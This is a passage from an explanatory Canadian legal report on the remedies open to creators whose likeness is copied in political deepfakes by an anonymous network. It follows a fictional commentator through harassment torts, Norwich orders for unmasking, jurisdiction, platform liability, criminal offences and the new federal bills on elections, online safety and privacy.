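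In the summer of 2026, *Miller v. Ahn* made the tort more useful to people whom influencers target. The case began as an online argument between Katerina Miller, a Toronto employment lawyer, and Jieun Ahn, a creator with more than 100,000 followers (Geist, 2026, *Unleashing the Trolls*). Miller answered Ahn's posts about Israel and Palestine with insults. Ahn then posted a video that showed Miller's personal and business pages and pointed out that anyone could review the firm. Followers posted fake reviews and sent antisemitic abuse and threats.

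The judge treated Ahn's encouragement of the followers, her approval of what they did and her refusal to call them off as part of her own conduct. The judge ordered her to take down two posts and stop publishing similar ones or information identifying Miller's family. The order was interim and based on largely uncontested evidence, but the judge thought Miller was very likely to succeed at trial.

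The parallel with the network is limited. Ahn named Miller and sent an audience after her, while the operator in Claire's case didn't name her and gave viewers no reason to contact her. *Miller* would become useful if the fake led people to abuse Claire and the operator encouraged them, or gave out her address. It also suggests that ignoring a request to stop can count against a defendant. If Claire complained and the operator responded with ten more fakes of her, she could argue that the campaign now targeted her.

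Claire may have a better chance in Alberta, where a judge recognised a general tort of harassment in *Alberta Health Services v. Johnston* (2023). It covers repeated communications that the defendant should have known were unwelcome. They must also attack a person's dignity or be foreseeably distressing, and they must cause harm. Claire wouldn't have to prove conduct as extreme as in *Caplan*, but she would still need more than one video.

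In both provinces, a court order can be more useful than damages. In *Caplan*, Corbett transferred ownership of the abusive posts to the plaintiffs so they could have the posts removed without relying on the woman who wrote them. A creator facing dozens of fakes could ask for a similar order.

### Claims by province

Claire could bring several of these claims in one lawsuit, but she wouldn't receive full damages for the same harm under each. The row of the table that applies to Jasmin Laine or Ron Butler depends on their home provinces, which are unconfirmed. Defamation is available in every row.

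| Province | Claim over the use of her face or voice | False light and harassment | Claire's best claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | Statute covers a name or portrait in advertising or trade; a general privacy claim needs a reasonable expectation of privacy | False light unlikely; harassment doubtful | Defamation |
| Alberta | Appropriation of personality, if the operator had a commercial purpose | False light unsettled; a trial judge accepted harassment in 2023 | Defamation, plus harassment if the fakes continue |
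| Saskatchewan | Statute also covers other purposes of gain | Unsettled | Defamation, unless she can show gain |
| Manitoba | Statute also covers other purposes of gain | Unsettled | Defamation, unless she can show gain |
| Ontario | Appropriation of personality, if the operator gained commercially | Trial judges have accepted both | False light together with defamation |
| Quebec | Civil Code covers any use other than legitimate public information | The Civil Code protects image and reputation directly | Image rights |
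| Newfoundland and Labrador | Statute covers any "advantage" to the user | Unsettled | Statutory privacy claim |
| New Brunswick, Nova Scotia and Prince Edward Island | Appropriation of personality, with little local case law | Unsettled | Defamation |

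## Finding an anonymous operator abroad and reaching the platforms

Claire, the fictional commentator, has several good claims against whoever made her deepfake, but she would have only an account name. To collect damages, she would have to find out who runs the account, bring that person before a judge and locate something they own. Otherwise she would have to turn to TikTok or Meta. No creator whom the network copied is known to have sued, before or since the McGill report of November 2026.

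### The Norwich order

Platforms generally won't identify a user without a court order, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). In Canada, the usual order is a Norwich order, which makes an uninvolved third party, such as a platform, disclose information identifying a wrongdoer. The name comes from a 1974 English case in which the drug company Norwich Pharmacal made customs officials name the importers infringing its patent.

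In *Rogers Communications Inc. v. Voltage Pictures, LLC* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada set out what a copyright owner has to show. Judges use much the same test for defamation:

- The owner has a genuine claim against the unknown person.
- The third party is involved in the dispute in some way and isn't just a bystander.
- The third party is the only practical source of the information.
- The third party will receive reasonable compensation for its costs.
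- The public interest in disclosure outweighs the privacy concerns.

TikTok is involved because it hosts the video, and nobody else is likely to know who opened the account. The operator's privacy is a weak objection to disclosure when the account exists to deceive people, but judges are careful with anonymous political speech. *Cyber Libel Updates* describes *Olsen v. Facebook* (2016), in which a Nova Scotia judge agreed to unmask two anonymous posters but not a third, who had only posted a cartoon that might have been fair comment on local government.

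Courts have disagreed about how strong the claim must be. Some Ontario judges want a prima facie case, meaning evidence that would win if nobody answered it, so Claire should prepare for that. She should include a full transcript of the fake, because a former Ontario mayor lost a similar application in 2011 partly because she hadn't quoted the exact words she was complaining about. Mondaq reports that the producers of a *Hellboy* film had to apply twice before the Federal Court ordered an internet provider to identify people who had shared the film.

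Claire can also sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then ask for the records within that lawsuit. In *Lesser v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025), an Ontario associate judge said he had no power to grant a Norwich order but could reach the same result under Rule 30.10, which covers documents held by anyone outside the lawsuit. Neither Meta nor the internet provider took a position on the request, and he granted it on the day of the hearing.

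Speed matters because platforms don't keep records forever. TikTok has already removed accounts from the network, CTV News reported, and how long it will keep their data is unknown. In *AIO Asset Consulting Ltd v Tummillo* (2025), a Toronto contractor asked an Ontario judge for urgent help with Instagram accounts that called him a criminal. Five days after the date on his notice of motion, the judge ordered Meta to preserve any information about the posters' identities. She didn't yet order Meta to hand it over, because Meta hadn't had a chance to respond.

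### What the records can reveal

A platform may have the account holder's name, email address, phone number, IP addresses and country of registration. An IP address usually leads to an internet provider, which may need a separate order before it names the customer. In *Latner v. Doe* (2010), also in *Cyber Libel Updates*, Google and Photobucket supplied an address that led to the plaintiff's brother, and the plaintiff needed another order to question him under oath. In a British Columbia case, *Pierce v. Canjex Publishing* (2011), an earlier search had failed because the provider couldn't supply its customer logs.

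The records are much less useful if the operator lied. Anyone can register with a false name and a disposable email address and connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location. Even if the platform complied fully, Claire might get only a false name and an IP address belonging to a VPN company that keeps no logs.

Genuine account details might also fail to identify the operator. Steel and co-authors found that some of the accounts were registered in China. China requires people to show identification to get a phone number, so a Chinese number might identify a real person, but only if the phone company discloses who holds it. A Canadian judge can't compel that company to answer, and as of 2025 Canada hadn't joined the Hague treaty on collecting evidence abroad.

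The records could still help if they showed that one phone or device controlled many of the accounts. Claire could then argue that the fakes were a single campaign and the platform should remove all the accounts together. The records might even lead to a client in Canada who paid for the videos, which would make the rest of her case far easier.

Canadian courts have ordered American platforms to disclose user information. An Alberta judge ordered Bluesky to produce an unidentified user's direct messages in *Terrigno v Petzold* (2025), according to the law firm Miller Thomson, and Cambridge LLP (2025) describes another Canadian order requiring X to provide identifying information. If Meta refused to obey such an order, Claire could ask a federal court in California to order disclosure, since American law lets people involved in foreign lawsuits seek evidence in the United States. In *Jones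 v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), people suing for defamation in New York asked that court to make Meta and Pinterest disclose data about anonymous accounts. Claire should ask for account records rather than private messages, because American law generally stops platforms from giving private messages to civil litigants.

### Whether a Canadian court can hear the case

A Canadian court needs a real connection with the dispute before it can hear a case against someone abroad. In *Club Resorts Ltd. v. Van Breda* (2012), which concerned accidents at Cuban resorts, the Supreme Court of Canada listed four connections that are normally enough: the defendant lives in the province, does business there, or committed the tort there, or the dispute involves a contract made there.

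Claire can rely on the place of the tort. Defamation happens wherever someone sees the material, so a single viewer in Ontario gives an Ontario court an initial basis for hearing her case. The location of a newer tort such as false light is less settled, but the same video would support both claims.

The defendant can still argue that another country's court is clearly more suitable. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that argument in *Haaretz.com v. Goldhar* (2018) and stopped the Ontario case. Mitchell Goldhar, a Canadian businessman who owned the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv, had sued an Israeli newspaper over an article about how he ran the team. Only 200 to 300 people had read it in Canada, compared with about 70,000 in Israel, where most of the likely witnesses lived.

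Claire's case, by contrast, is tied to Canada, because the fake is about Canadian trade and her followers, sponsor and reputation are there. The operator would also have to appear and explain where they live to argue that another court would be better, which someone hiding behind 293 accounts is unlikely to do.

### Serving the operator and collecting damages

Claire must then notify the operator of the lawsuit, which lawyers call service. Canada and China both belong to the Hague Service Convention, so if she has an address for the operator in China, she has to send translated papers through the Chinese authorities, which can take many months.

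The convention doesn't apply when the defendant's address is unknown, and a judge may then allow another method. In *Burke v. John Does #1 to #18* (2013), a British Columbia judge let the plaintiff notify anonymous message board users by private message. Claire could propose messaging the operator on TikTok, but that wouldn't work once TikTok had closed the account, so she should ask for the operator's email address in the disclosure application, even if she wants the account gone immediately.

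An operator who ignores the claim will probably lose by default, but the judgment only helps if the operator has assets where a court will enforce it. Canada and China had no general treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments as of 2025, so Claire would have to persuade a Chinese court to recognise hers. If the operator kept money in the United States, the SPEECH Act of 2010 would bar American courts from enforcing a defamation judgment unless it met American free speech standards.

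She could sue in the operator's own country instead, but the deadline there might be shorter. In April 2007, the plaintiff in the Quebec case *A.B. c. Google* (2026) discovered a year-old post on a website that falsely called him a convicted child molester. That November, a New York lawyer told him the one-year limit for suing the author had run out on 5 April.

### Which company to sue, and where

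Claire's other option is to sue the platform. For Instagram, the defendant would be Meta Platforms, Inc., in California. As of 2025, TikTok's general terms for users outside the United States and Europe named TikTok Pte. Ltd., in Singapore. Companies reorganise, so she should check the current terms before filing.

Those terms may also say where users have to bring disputes. In 2025, Meta generally let consumers outside the United States sue in their own country, but it could argue that a creator with sponsors was using Instagram as a business and had to sue in California. TikTok's general terms required disputes to be arbitrated in Singapore. Both companies may have changed their terms since.

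The Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce a clause of this kind in *Douez v. Facebook* (2017). Deborah Douez of British Columbia sued Facebook for using members' names and pictures in advertisements without their consent, but its terms required her to sue in California. Four of the seven judges let her case proceed in British Columbia, mainly because privacy rights are important and users cannot negotiate Facebook's terms. Claire could make the same arguments in a case about her face and voice.

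An arbitration clause is harder to escape because provincial laws generally require judges to enforce it. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal of a decision that sent a proposed class action over Google's advertising prices to arbitration (Singh, 2024, *Supreme Court denies leave to appeal stay of Google ad price-fixing class*). Claire's best precedent against such a clause is *Uber v. Heller* (2020), in which the court rejected terms that would have made an Ontario driver pay about US$14,500 to begin arbitration in the Netherlands. Some provinces also protect consumers from these clauses. She could also argue that her complaint is about a stranger's video, not her own use of TikTok.

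### When a platform is liable for a user's video

Outside Quebec, a platform that knows about a defamatory post and leaves it up may become legally responsible for publishing it. Canadian courts haven't settled how that rule applies to social media companies. A host that didn't know about the post has a much stronger defence, so Claire's report to TikTok would also be evidence that TikTok knew.

Quebec's rule is clearer. Section 22 of its information technology law protects hosts from liability for what users store, but a host "may incur responsibility" if it learns that someone is using the material for an illicit activity and doesn't promptly block access. The same section has a similar rule for search engines, which was at issue in *A.B.*

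Google had removed the link to the false accusation from its Canadian results several times at the plaintiff's request. In December 2015 it refused another request and kept the link, without a title or excerpt. It relied on *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that merely linking to a defamatory page doesn't count as publishing it. In February 2026 the Quebec Court of Appeal ruled that *Crookes* didn't protect Google in Quebec and that Google had to act once it knew the content was illicit. The court cut the plaintiff's compensation from $500,000 to $25,000 but added $1.5 million in punitive damages.

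Sookman (2026), a Canadian technology lawyer, thinks the court misread section 22. He reads "may incur responsibility" to mean only that the company loses its protection, so the plaintiff must still find a ground for liability elsewhere, such as in the Civil Code. That is a reasonable reading of "may". But even if he is right, Claire would be in a stronger position than the plaintiff in *A.B.*, because TikTok stores and plays the fake itself and couldn't claim to offer only a link.

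Claire would have more trouble showing that the video was clearly illicit. In *A.B.*, Google never disputed that the accusation was false, and the trial judge stressed that section 22 requires a degree of certainty. A moderator can't be expected to know from Claire's word alone that a video is fake. If she sends the original beside the copy and explains that Quebec law protects her image, TikTok will find it much harder to claim later that it didn't know.

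The ruling may not last, because both sides have asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal. At the end of June, the court's docket for *A.B. v. Google LLC* (2026) showed no decision on either request, and any later decision is unconfirmed.

The musician Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in 2026 over a summary by Google's own AI that falsely identified him as a sex offender, but The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) reported in August that he had dropped the case. A ruling might have helped creators targeted by deepfakes made with a platform's own AI tool, though nobody has shown that the network used one.

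### The trade agreement's clause on platforms

Platforms have another argument under the Canada–United States–Mexico trade agreement (CUSMA). Article 19.17 says the three countries may not treat a platform as the creator of other people's material when deciding whether it is liable for harm. The article is modelled on Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts.

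Google argued in *A.B.* that Quebec law therefore had to protect it as broadly as Section 230 would. The trial judge disagreed, as Sookman (2023) explained in *Google liable for $500,000 in damages for not delisting defamatory information*, and found Google at fault as an intermediary, not as a creator of content. Stephens (2023), who writes about copyright and trade, points to a footnote that lets Canada comply through its existing legal doctrines, and notes that the clause did not lead Parliament to change the law. However, Sookman thinks the 2026 appeal decision may conflict with the agreement.

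Even if he is right, a treaty doesn't automatically override Canadian law. Judges try to interpret laws consistently with Canada's treaties, but a breach of the treaty is mainly a matter for the governments involved. The clause also still permits courts to order platforms to take content down, according to *CDA 230 Goes North American* by CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic.

The clause could matter more for new legislation. The campaign group OpenMedia (2025) argues that the clause obstructs rules on how platforms design their systems, such as the duties Ottawa has proposed. The United States declined to renew the agreement on 1 July 2026, starting annual reviews through 2036, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*. The clause is still in place but could change in that time.

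### Ordering a platform to remove the video

A Canadian judge can order a platform to help stop a wrong even if the platform did nothing wrong. The leading case is *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.* (2017). Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused the distributor Datalink of using its trade secrets to make a competing product. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location.

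Google removed 345 of Datalink's web pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved its products to new pages. The Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide. The judges asked whether there was a serious issue to try, whether Equustek would suffer harm that money couldn't repair, and whether the harm of refusing the order outweighed the burden on Google. Google could comply easily, and Datalink depended on Google's search results to find customers.

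Claire could argue that TikTok is even closer to the harm, because it hosts the fake and recommends it. The operator, like Datalink, is out of reach and can replace whatever the platform removes. But Equustek was trying to stop illegal sales, while Claire would be asking a judge to order the removal of political speech before trial. Canadian judges are cautious about that in defamation cases and usually want very clear evidence, which the original footage might provide.

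Google then went to a federal court in California, where a judge temporarily barred Equustek in November 2017 from enforcing the order in the United States because it conflicted with Section 230. The judge made the ruling permanent the next month. The Canadian order remained in force, and a British Columbia judge refused to change it in 2018, so Google could still face penalties in Canada for disobeying it.

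The judges in *A.B.* avoided such a conflict by limiting their order to Quebec. They noted that countries balance free expression and reputation differently, and that Google now sends people searching from Canada to its Canadian results. Claire should likewise ask mainly for the video to be blocked in Canada, where her followers and sponsor are. An American company has less reason to fight an order limited to Canada, although a viewer with a VPN could get around it.

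The contractor in *AIO* got his removal order quickly. At the same hearing, the judge told Meta to delete the posts, reasoning that Meta could restore them after a short period if it had a good objection. The contractor had strong evidence of who was behind the accounts, because they had shown the inside of a house he was renovating. Claire wouldn't have such evidence, but her proof that the video was false would be better than most.

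### Costs, time and suing together

Claire would almost certainly pay her own lawyer far more than she would pay a platform to look up a user. In *Rogers*, the internet provider wanted $100 an hour plus tax, and the first judge expected the work to take an hour, for a total of about $113. He also awarded the provider $500 for the hearing. The Supreme Court of Canada later confirmed that the claimant pays the reasonable cost of obeying a Norwich order, but not the cost of work that the notice and notice rules already require. It sent the case back to the judge to set the amount.

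Suing a platform for damages can take years. The plaintiff in *A.B.* filed his claim in March 2016, won at trial seven years later and was still in court in 2026. Equustek's case began in 2011 and reached a Supreme Court decision six years later. A creator who wants a video removed this month should therefore ask for an interim order and pursue damages later.

Several creators could reduce the cost by applying for the operator's records together. If an application costs $C$, $n$ creators share it equally and each could collect damages of $A$, the application is worth its price only if the chance $p$ of reaching an operator who can pay satisfies

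$$p>\frac{C}{nA}$$

Suppose the application costs $12,000, an invented figure, and each creator would receive $35,000, as the plaintiffs in *Browne v. Picart* did. To break even, one creator acting alone would need a 34% chance of success, while ten creators sharing the application would need only 3.4%. A 34% chance is far too optimistic when the operator is probably in Asia. The real threshold is higher in both cases because the creators would also have to pay for the lawsuit, and for ten creators it rises further if one operator might not have enough money for ten awards.

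Creators who applied jointly would also have better evidence. If one phone number was used to open accounts that copied several creators, each creator could use that fact. But they would first have to find one another, and nobody has published a full list of the people the network copied.

A class action would make more sense against a platform than against the operators, who may never pay anyone. One person sues on behalf of a group, usually with a law firm that takes its fee from the winnings. Each creator's case would raise the same questions of when TikTok learned about the network and whether it acted promptly. But each fake has a different script and did different damage, so a judge might decide the cases had too little in common. The group could also be too small to interest a law firm.

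*Douez* is the most encouraging example. Facebook's use of people's faces affected a very large group in much the same way, and the case ended in a $51 million settlement, but only about 13 years after Douez sued. The copied creators would have a harder case because a stranger used their faces, not the platform itself. Quebec would probably be the best place to try, because of its image rights and the ruling in *A.B.*

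## Police, regulators and the new federal laws

Police and regulators investigate at no charge to the victim, and they can demand records that Claire, the fictional commentator, would need a lawyer and a judge to get. But each can act only on wrongs covered by the laws it enforces. Canada's recent measures on deepfakes mostly concern sexual images, children and candidates for office, which leaves out a non-sexual deepfake of a commentator talking about tariffs.

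### Going to the police

Claire would report the video to her local police and ask for a file number. She should bring her saved evidence and ask the police to secure the account's records quickly. Under the Criminal Code, an officer can require a company to keep data for 21 days without a judge's approval, and can then apply for an order to obtain it. That could produce the same information as a Norwich order for free, but the police decide whether her case is worth the effort.

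No Criminal Code offence appears to cover deepfakes in general, so the police would have to use an older one. Section 372, on false information, is the closest fit for the invented ultimatum. It applies to anyone who uses telecommunications to convey information they know is false, with intent to injure or alarm a person. The maximum sentence is two years.

The operator knew that Claire had never announced a 48-hour deadline, and the news would alarm many Canadians. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the operator meant to alarm or injure someone and wasn't just seeking views. It is also unclear whether frightening the public at large is enough. The offence wouldn't cover a fake in which Claire predicts a good year for Canada. In *R. v. Zundel* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a broader offence of spreading false news because it violated freedom of expression, so prosecutors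 have reason to be careful with false political stories.

Identity fraud, under section 403, carries up to ten years in prison. The offender must fraudulently personate someone and intend, for example, to gain an advantage or to disadvantage that person or anyone else. Personating someone includes pretending to be them or using their identifying information as if it were one's own.

Intent may be easier to prove here than for false information, because an advantage doesn't have to be money. Personation is the difficulty, because the account has another name and its operator never claims to be Claire. A prosecutor could argue that making her appear to say something she didn't is a way of pretending to be her, but the defence would answer that the video depicts her and that nobody posed as her. Parliament rewrote a similarly worded election offence in 2026 to cover deepfakes, which suggests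 that the older wording doesn't clearly do so.

Defamatory libel is the criminal version of defamation. Under section 300, a person who publishes a libel they know is false can go to prison for up to five years. The material must be likely to injure someone's reputation by exposing them to hatred, contempt or ridicule, or be designed to insult them. The Supreme Court upheld this offence in *R. v. Lucas* (1998) but required proof that the accused meant to defame the victim. Claire's operator may have had no interest in her reputation, or may have wanted viewers to trust her. The charge would fit a fake in which she confesses to taking bribes much better than one in which she misreports the news.

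The offence of sharing intimate images without consent doesn't help, because it covers only nudity and sexual activity. The federal government introduced Bill C-16 in December 2025, partly to extend that offence to realistic sexual deepfakes. Whether Parliament has passed the bill is unconfirmed, but the change wouldn't affect Claire's case.

A 2024 national security law created an offence closer to what the network did. It applies to anyone who, at the direction of a foreign entity or in association with one, engages in deceptive conduct intended to influence a political process in Canada or the way people exercise a democratic right. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. It wouldn't matter that Claire is a private citizen, because the offence protects the political process rather than the person in the video. But prosecutors would have to prove the foreign connection, and nobody has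 shown who the network's operators were working for.

Canadian courts can try an offence committed partly abroad if it has a real and substantial link to Canada, and a fake aimed at Canadians during trade talks should meet that test. Arresting the operator would be much harder. As of 2025, Canada had no extradition treaty with China, where some of the accounts were registered.

The police can do more if the fake leads someone to threaten or stalk Claire. Threats and criminal harassment are offences that officers deal with regularly, and the person responsible may well live in Canada.

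### The Strong and Free Elections Act

Parliament has banned some political deepfakes through Bill C-25, the *Strong and Free Elections Act*. The federal government introduced the bill on 26 March 2026, building on recommendations from the public inquiry into foreign interference, according to the Government of Canada's backgrounder on the act (2026). The bill received royal assent on 18 June, seven weeks before the network posted its first videos.

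The impersonation rule in the 2019 version of the *Canada Elections Act* applied to people who falsely represented themselves as, for example, an election officer, or who caused someone else to do so. Someone who posted a deepfake of a party leader from an account called Raven could therefore argue that nobody had posed as the leader.

The current *Canada Elections Act* closes that gap. It is now an offence, "with intent to mislead", to create an image "likely to be mistaken for an image" of a protected person. The same section bans imitations of the person's voice, recordings that falsely represent what they said, and the distribution of any of this material. The protected people are:

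- the Chief Electoral Officer, the Commissioner of Canada Elections, election officers, and people who act for them;
- leaders of registered or eligible parties, and people authorised to act for a registered party or riding association;
- candidates and people authorised to act for them;
- potential candidates, prospective candidates, and contestants for a nomination or a party leadership.

Claire isn't on the list, but she would be if she ran for a nomination or if a party authorised her to act for it. Praising a party on her own channel wouldn't be enough, and a party's payment for one sponsored video probably wouldn't be either. Nothing confirmed about Jasmin Laine or Ron Butler puts either of them in a protected group.

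An accused person can avoid conviction by establishing that the material was "manifestly for the purpose of parody or satire". The word "manifestly" suggests that a private joke isn't a defence if viewers couldn't tell it was a joke. Claire's operator would probably fail that test, but they don't need a defence because the section doesn't protect her.

The wording doesn't limit the offence to campaigns, so it also protects party leaders between them. Changes to the *Canada Elections Act* don't normally apply to an election called within six months, but Parliament made an exception for this change. Under the *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026), the offence also applies outside Canada. In the most serious cases, the penalties section of the *Canada Elections Act* allows a fine of up to $50,000, five years in prison or both. There is no deadline for starting a prosecution.

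Two related offences depend less on whose face appears. One covers false statements about voting, such as who may vote, where and when, or what the results were. An operator who used a fake of Claire to give people the wrong date for a federal election would commit this offence if they knew the date was wrong and meant to affect or disrupt the election. The other covers material falsely presented as coming from a party, a candidate or an election official. In deciding whether material was presented that way, a court may consider whether it used the face or voice of a public figure associated with the party. A fake of a well-known party supporter under the party's logo might qualify. The Raven and Andrei Jikh videos are presented as a creator's own opinion, not as a party's message.

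Claire would take a complaint to the Commissioner of Canada Elections, who enforces these rules. Under the Act's enforcement amendments, the Commissioner can ask a judge to order people to preserve and hand over records. The Commissioner can also share information with foreign governments that have signed an agreement to protect it. During an election period, the Commissioner can ask a court to stop a likely offence, normally with 48 hours' notice. The Act's administrative fines don't cover deepfakes, so punishing an operator would require a prosecution.

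The network's videos dealt with Alberta's referendum, the elections in Quebec and British Columbia, and the US midterms, none of which is a Canadian federal election. Provincial law covers the first three, and American law covers the midterms. Cole Bennett's complaint about the referendum fakes would therefore go to Elections Alberta. Whether Alberta's rules protect a commentator's likeness is unconfirmed.

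There is a reasonable case for keeping the federal list short. A false statement from a candidate or an election official can change a vote directly, and a criminal ban on misleading images of anyone who discusses politics would cover a vast amount of speech. But political influencers also have large audiences, so an operator can reach voters without breaking the deepfake rule by copying an influencer instead of a candidate.

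### What the Safe Social Media Act would cover

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, targets platforms, which are easier to find than anonymous operators. The federal government introduced it on 10 June 2026 (Government of Canada, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*), but it isn't law yet. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

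The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and require large social media services to reduce the risk that users see harmful content. The first-reading text from the Parliament of Canada defines harmful content as:

- intimate content shared without consent, including realistic AI-made images;
- content that sexually victimises a child or revictimises a survivor;
- content that induces a child to harm themselves;
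- content used to bully a child;
- content that foments hatred;
- content that incites violence;
- terrorism or violent extremism content.

The list doesn't include impersonation or political disinformation. A script that vilified Americans as a people might count as fomenting hatred, because national origin is a prohibited ground of discrimination. But the bill excludes content that only expresses dislike or offends, so an ordinary rant about American tariffs wouldn't qualify.

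The rule on synthetic content would help Claire more. The bill defines synthetic content as a representation of a person, event or other subject that people are likely to mistake for an authentic recording, and a convincing lip-sync deepfake fits that definition. Platforms would have to take adequate measures to label such content, as far as is reasonable, if it meets criteria the government would later set by regulation.

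The duty could improve on TikTok's poor record of labelling the network's videos. But the Commission would have to consider what is technically feasible, so a platform could argue that lip-sync fakes are too hard to identify. The Commission would also have to consider how well the platform avoids labelling genuine videos as synthetic. A false label could make followers doubt something a commentator actually said.

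Another section would require platforms to label content that automated accounts have made more prominent, but only if it is already one of the seven kinds of harmful content. The section wouldn't apply to Claire's fake, even if bots had spread it to millions of people.

### Complaints, penalties and access to data

The difference between a sexual deepfake and a political one would be greatest at the complaint stage. Suppose the operator had made a realistic nude video of Claire. Once she flagged it, the platform would normally have 24 hours to block it in Canada, unless it dismissed her flag as frivolous or a duplicate. If the platform didn't block the video, she could complain to the Commission. According to privacylawyer.ca (2026), she would first have to use her best efforts to get the platform to act through its own procedures. Unless the Commission dismissed her complaint at the outset,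 it would have to order the platform to block the video while it decided the case.

For the tariff video, she could only make a "submission" to the Commission, for example saying that TikTok hadn't labelled it. The Commission could pass the submission on to TikTok without naming her, but it wouldn't have to rule on her case or order the video's removal. Many submissions about the same failure could still persuade it to investigate TikTok's labelling in general.

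The Commission could issue compliance orders and impose financial penalties. The bill would base the maximum penalty on the revenue of a platform's whole corporate group, so a company couldn't lower it by running its Canadian service through a small subsidiary. The exact maximums are unconfirmed.

The bill could also help researchers find the next network earlier. The Commission could accredit research organisations and order platforms to give them data for approved projects. With platforms' internal data, a team like McGill's might connect accounts that don't share telltale typing errors. The project would have to relate to the bill's purposes, and the platform could object on grounds of undue hardship.

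### The arguments over the bill

The federal government argues that voluntary action by the platforms hasn't kept up with the scale and severity of online harm. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* places responsibility on the companies because they design the systems that recommend and spread content. The network's reach supports that argument, because most of its plays probably came from the platforms' recommendations.

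The Canadian Constitution Foundation's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, Explained* objects that the commissioners' job would be "to police speech for all Canadians". Supporters reply that the bill orders platforms to remove only the two kinds of sexual content. McGill University's Taylor Owen asked Conservative members of the committee, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?"

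That is a good answer to the claim that the bill bans opinions, but it doesn't address how companies respond to risk. According to MediaPolicy.ca, critics worry that the threat of multimillion-dollar fines would encourage platforms to remove lawful speech to be safe. The bill could therefore hurt political commentators as well as help them, because they post heated material that a nervous moderator might take down. Under the bill, the duty to reduce harmful content doesn't require measures that unreasonably limit users' expression, but companies aren't forbidden from going further than the law requires.

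The bill's age checks are also disputed. It would bar people under 16 from specified services unless the Commission exempted a service with adequate safeguards for children. Some adults would have to prove their age with identification or a face scan, which is uncomfortable for creators whose faces strangers have already copied. In *OpenMedia to CHPC* (Schuler, 2026), the campaign group asked the committee to rethink the age checks, make the Commission more independent and add protections for rights to platforms' safety plans.

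Committee members could add impersonation to the list of harms, or let people complain about unlabelled deepfakes of themselves. The second change would be narrower and raise fewer objections about free speech, because the video could stay up with a label. Culture minister Marc Miller told the committee that he was open to amendments, but MediaPolicy.ca says ministers always say this and rarely mean it. Any change would also need the support of the government, which has a majority.

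### Complaining to the Privacy Commissioner

The federal Privacy Commissioner can already take complaints about how companies handle personal information. Claire doesn't need a lawyer to file one. She would write to TikTok first, then explain in her complaint what information the company had used, why she objected and how it had replied.

The complaint is based on the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which covers personal information that organisations collect, use or disclose in commercial activities. PIPEDA might not cover the operator if the fakes made no money, but TikTok is a business. Claire could argue that TikTok showed people false information about her without her consent, since PIPEDA requires consent and reasonable accuracy. TikTok would reply that a user posted the video and that she had published the original herself. There is no known finding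 on whether PIPEDA makes a platform responsible for a non-sexual deepfake that a user uploads.

PIPEDA can apply to a foreign company with a real and substantial connection to Canada. In *A.T. v. Globe24h.com* (2017), the Federal Court applied it to a Romanian website that republished Canadian court decisions and charged for quick removal. Republishing the decisions made them appear in searches for people's names. The court ordered the owner to take down the decisions and pay the complainant $5,000.

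In September 2025, the federal commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that TikTok had improperly collected children's personal information, and the company agreed to make changes. The case shows that TikTok will respond to Canadian regulators, but it concerned TikTok's own data collection. The commissioner has also dealt with deepfakes. A headline in BetaKit's *With update to Canada's privacy laws, feds are building a "super-regulator"* refers to a finding that X was still violating Canadian privacy law with deepfakes made by Grok. X offers Grok, an AI tool, on its platform, so it had a much more direct role than a platform that only hosts a video made elsewhere.

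The Commissioner's main weakness is enforcement. refdesk.ca's *Bill C-36* (2026) explains that the office can investigate and publish its findings but can't fine a company. Once Claire had the Commissioner's report, she could ask the Federal Court for an order and damages, including for humiliation. The Commissioner generally has a year to finish the report, so this route is far too slow to help with a video that gets most of its views in a few days.

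### The proposed privacy law

Bill C-36, which the federal government introduced on 15 June 2026, would replace these rules. In its announcement, the government acknowledged that the current law predates deepfakes (Government of Canada, 2026). The bill would let people ask companies to delete their data, "including AI deepfakes", according to *Canada's Bill C-36 introduces privacy reforms, enforcement changes* (White, 2026).

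The proposed deletion right could be the most useful proposal in Ottawa for a copied creator, because it wouldn't depend on nudity, candidacy, commercial gain or damage to reputation. Its value depends on whether "companies" includes a platform that stores a stranger's upload, or only a company that made the deepfake or collected the data itself. If it covers platforms, Claire could demand deletion from TikTok without finding the operator. Otherwise, she would have to send her request to an anonymous account that may not belong to a company.

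Under Bill C-36, the maximum penalty for a company would be 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $10 million if that is more, according to Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). For the most serious offences, the limits would rise to 5% and $25 million. The 3% limit applies once a company's revenue exceeds about $333 million a year, so a platform with revenue of $50 billion could face a penalty of up to $1.5 billion.

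The same commission, renamed the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, would enforce both bills. Geist (2026), in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, criticises giving five cabinet appointees responsibility for both online speech on the largest platforms and personal data at every organisation in the country. An overloaded regulator would be a particular problem for deepfake victims, whose complaints are much less useful after a few days. But a single commission would save Claire from having to work out which office to approach, since her case involves both privacy and what platforms must label. Bill C-36's progress since June is unconfirmed.

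### Exposing a foreign campaign

The federal government has also given more money to a unit of Global Affairs Canada that exposes foreign disinformation, as Serapio reported. The unit is almost certainly Rapid Response Mechanism Canada, which monitors foreign information campaigns and publishes some of its findings. It isn't a complaints office, and it can't compensate anyone or order a platform to remove a video.

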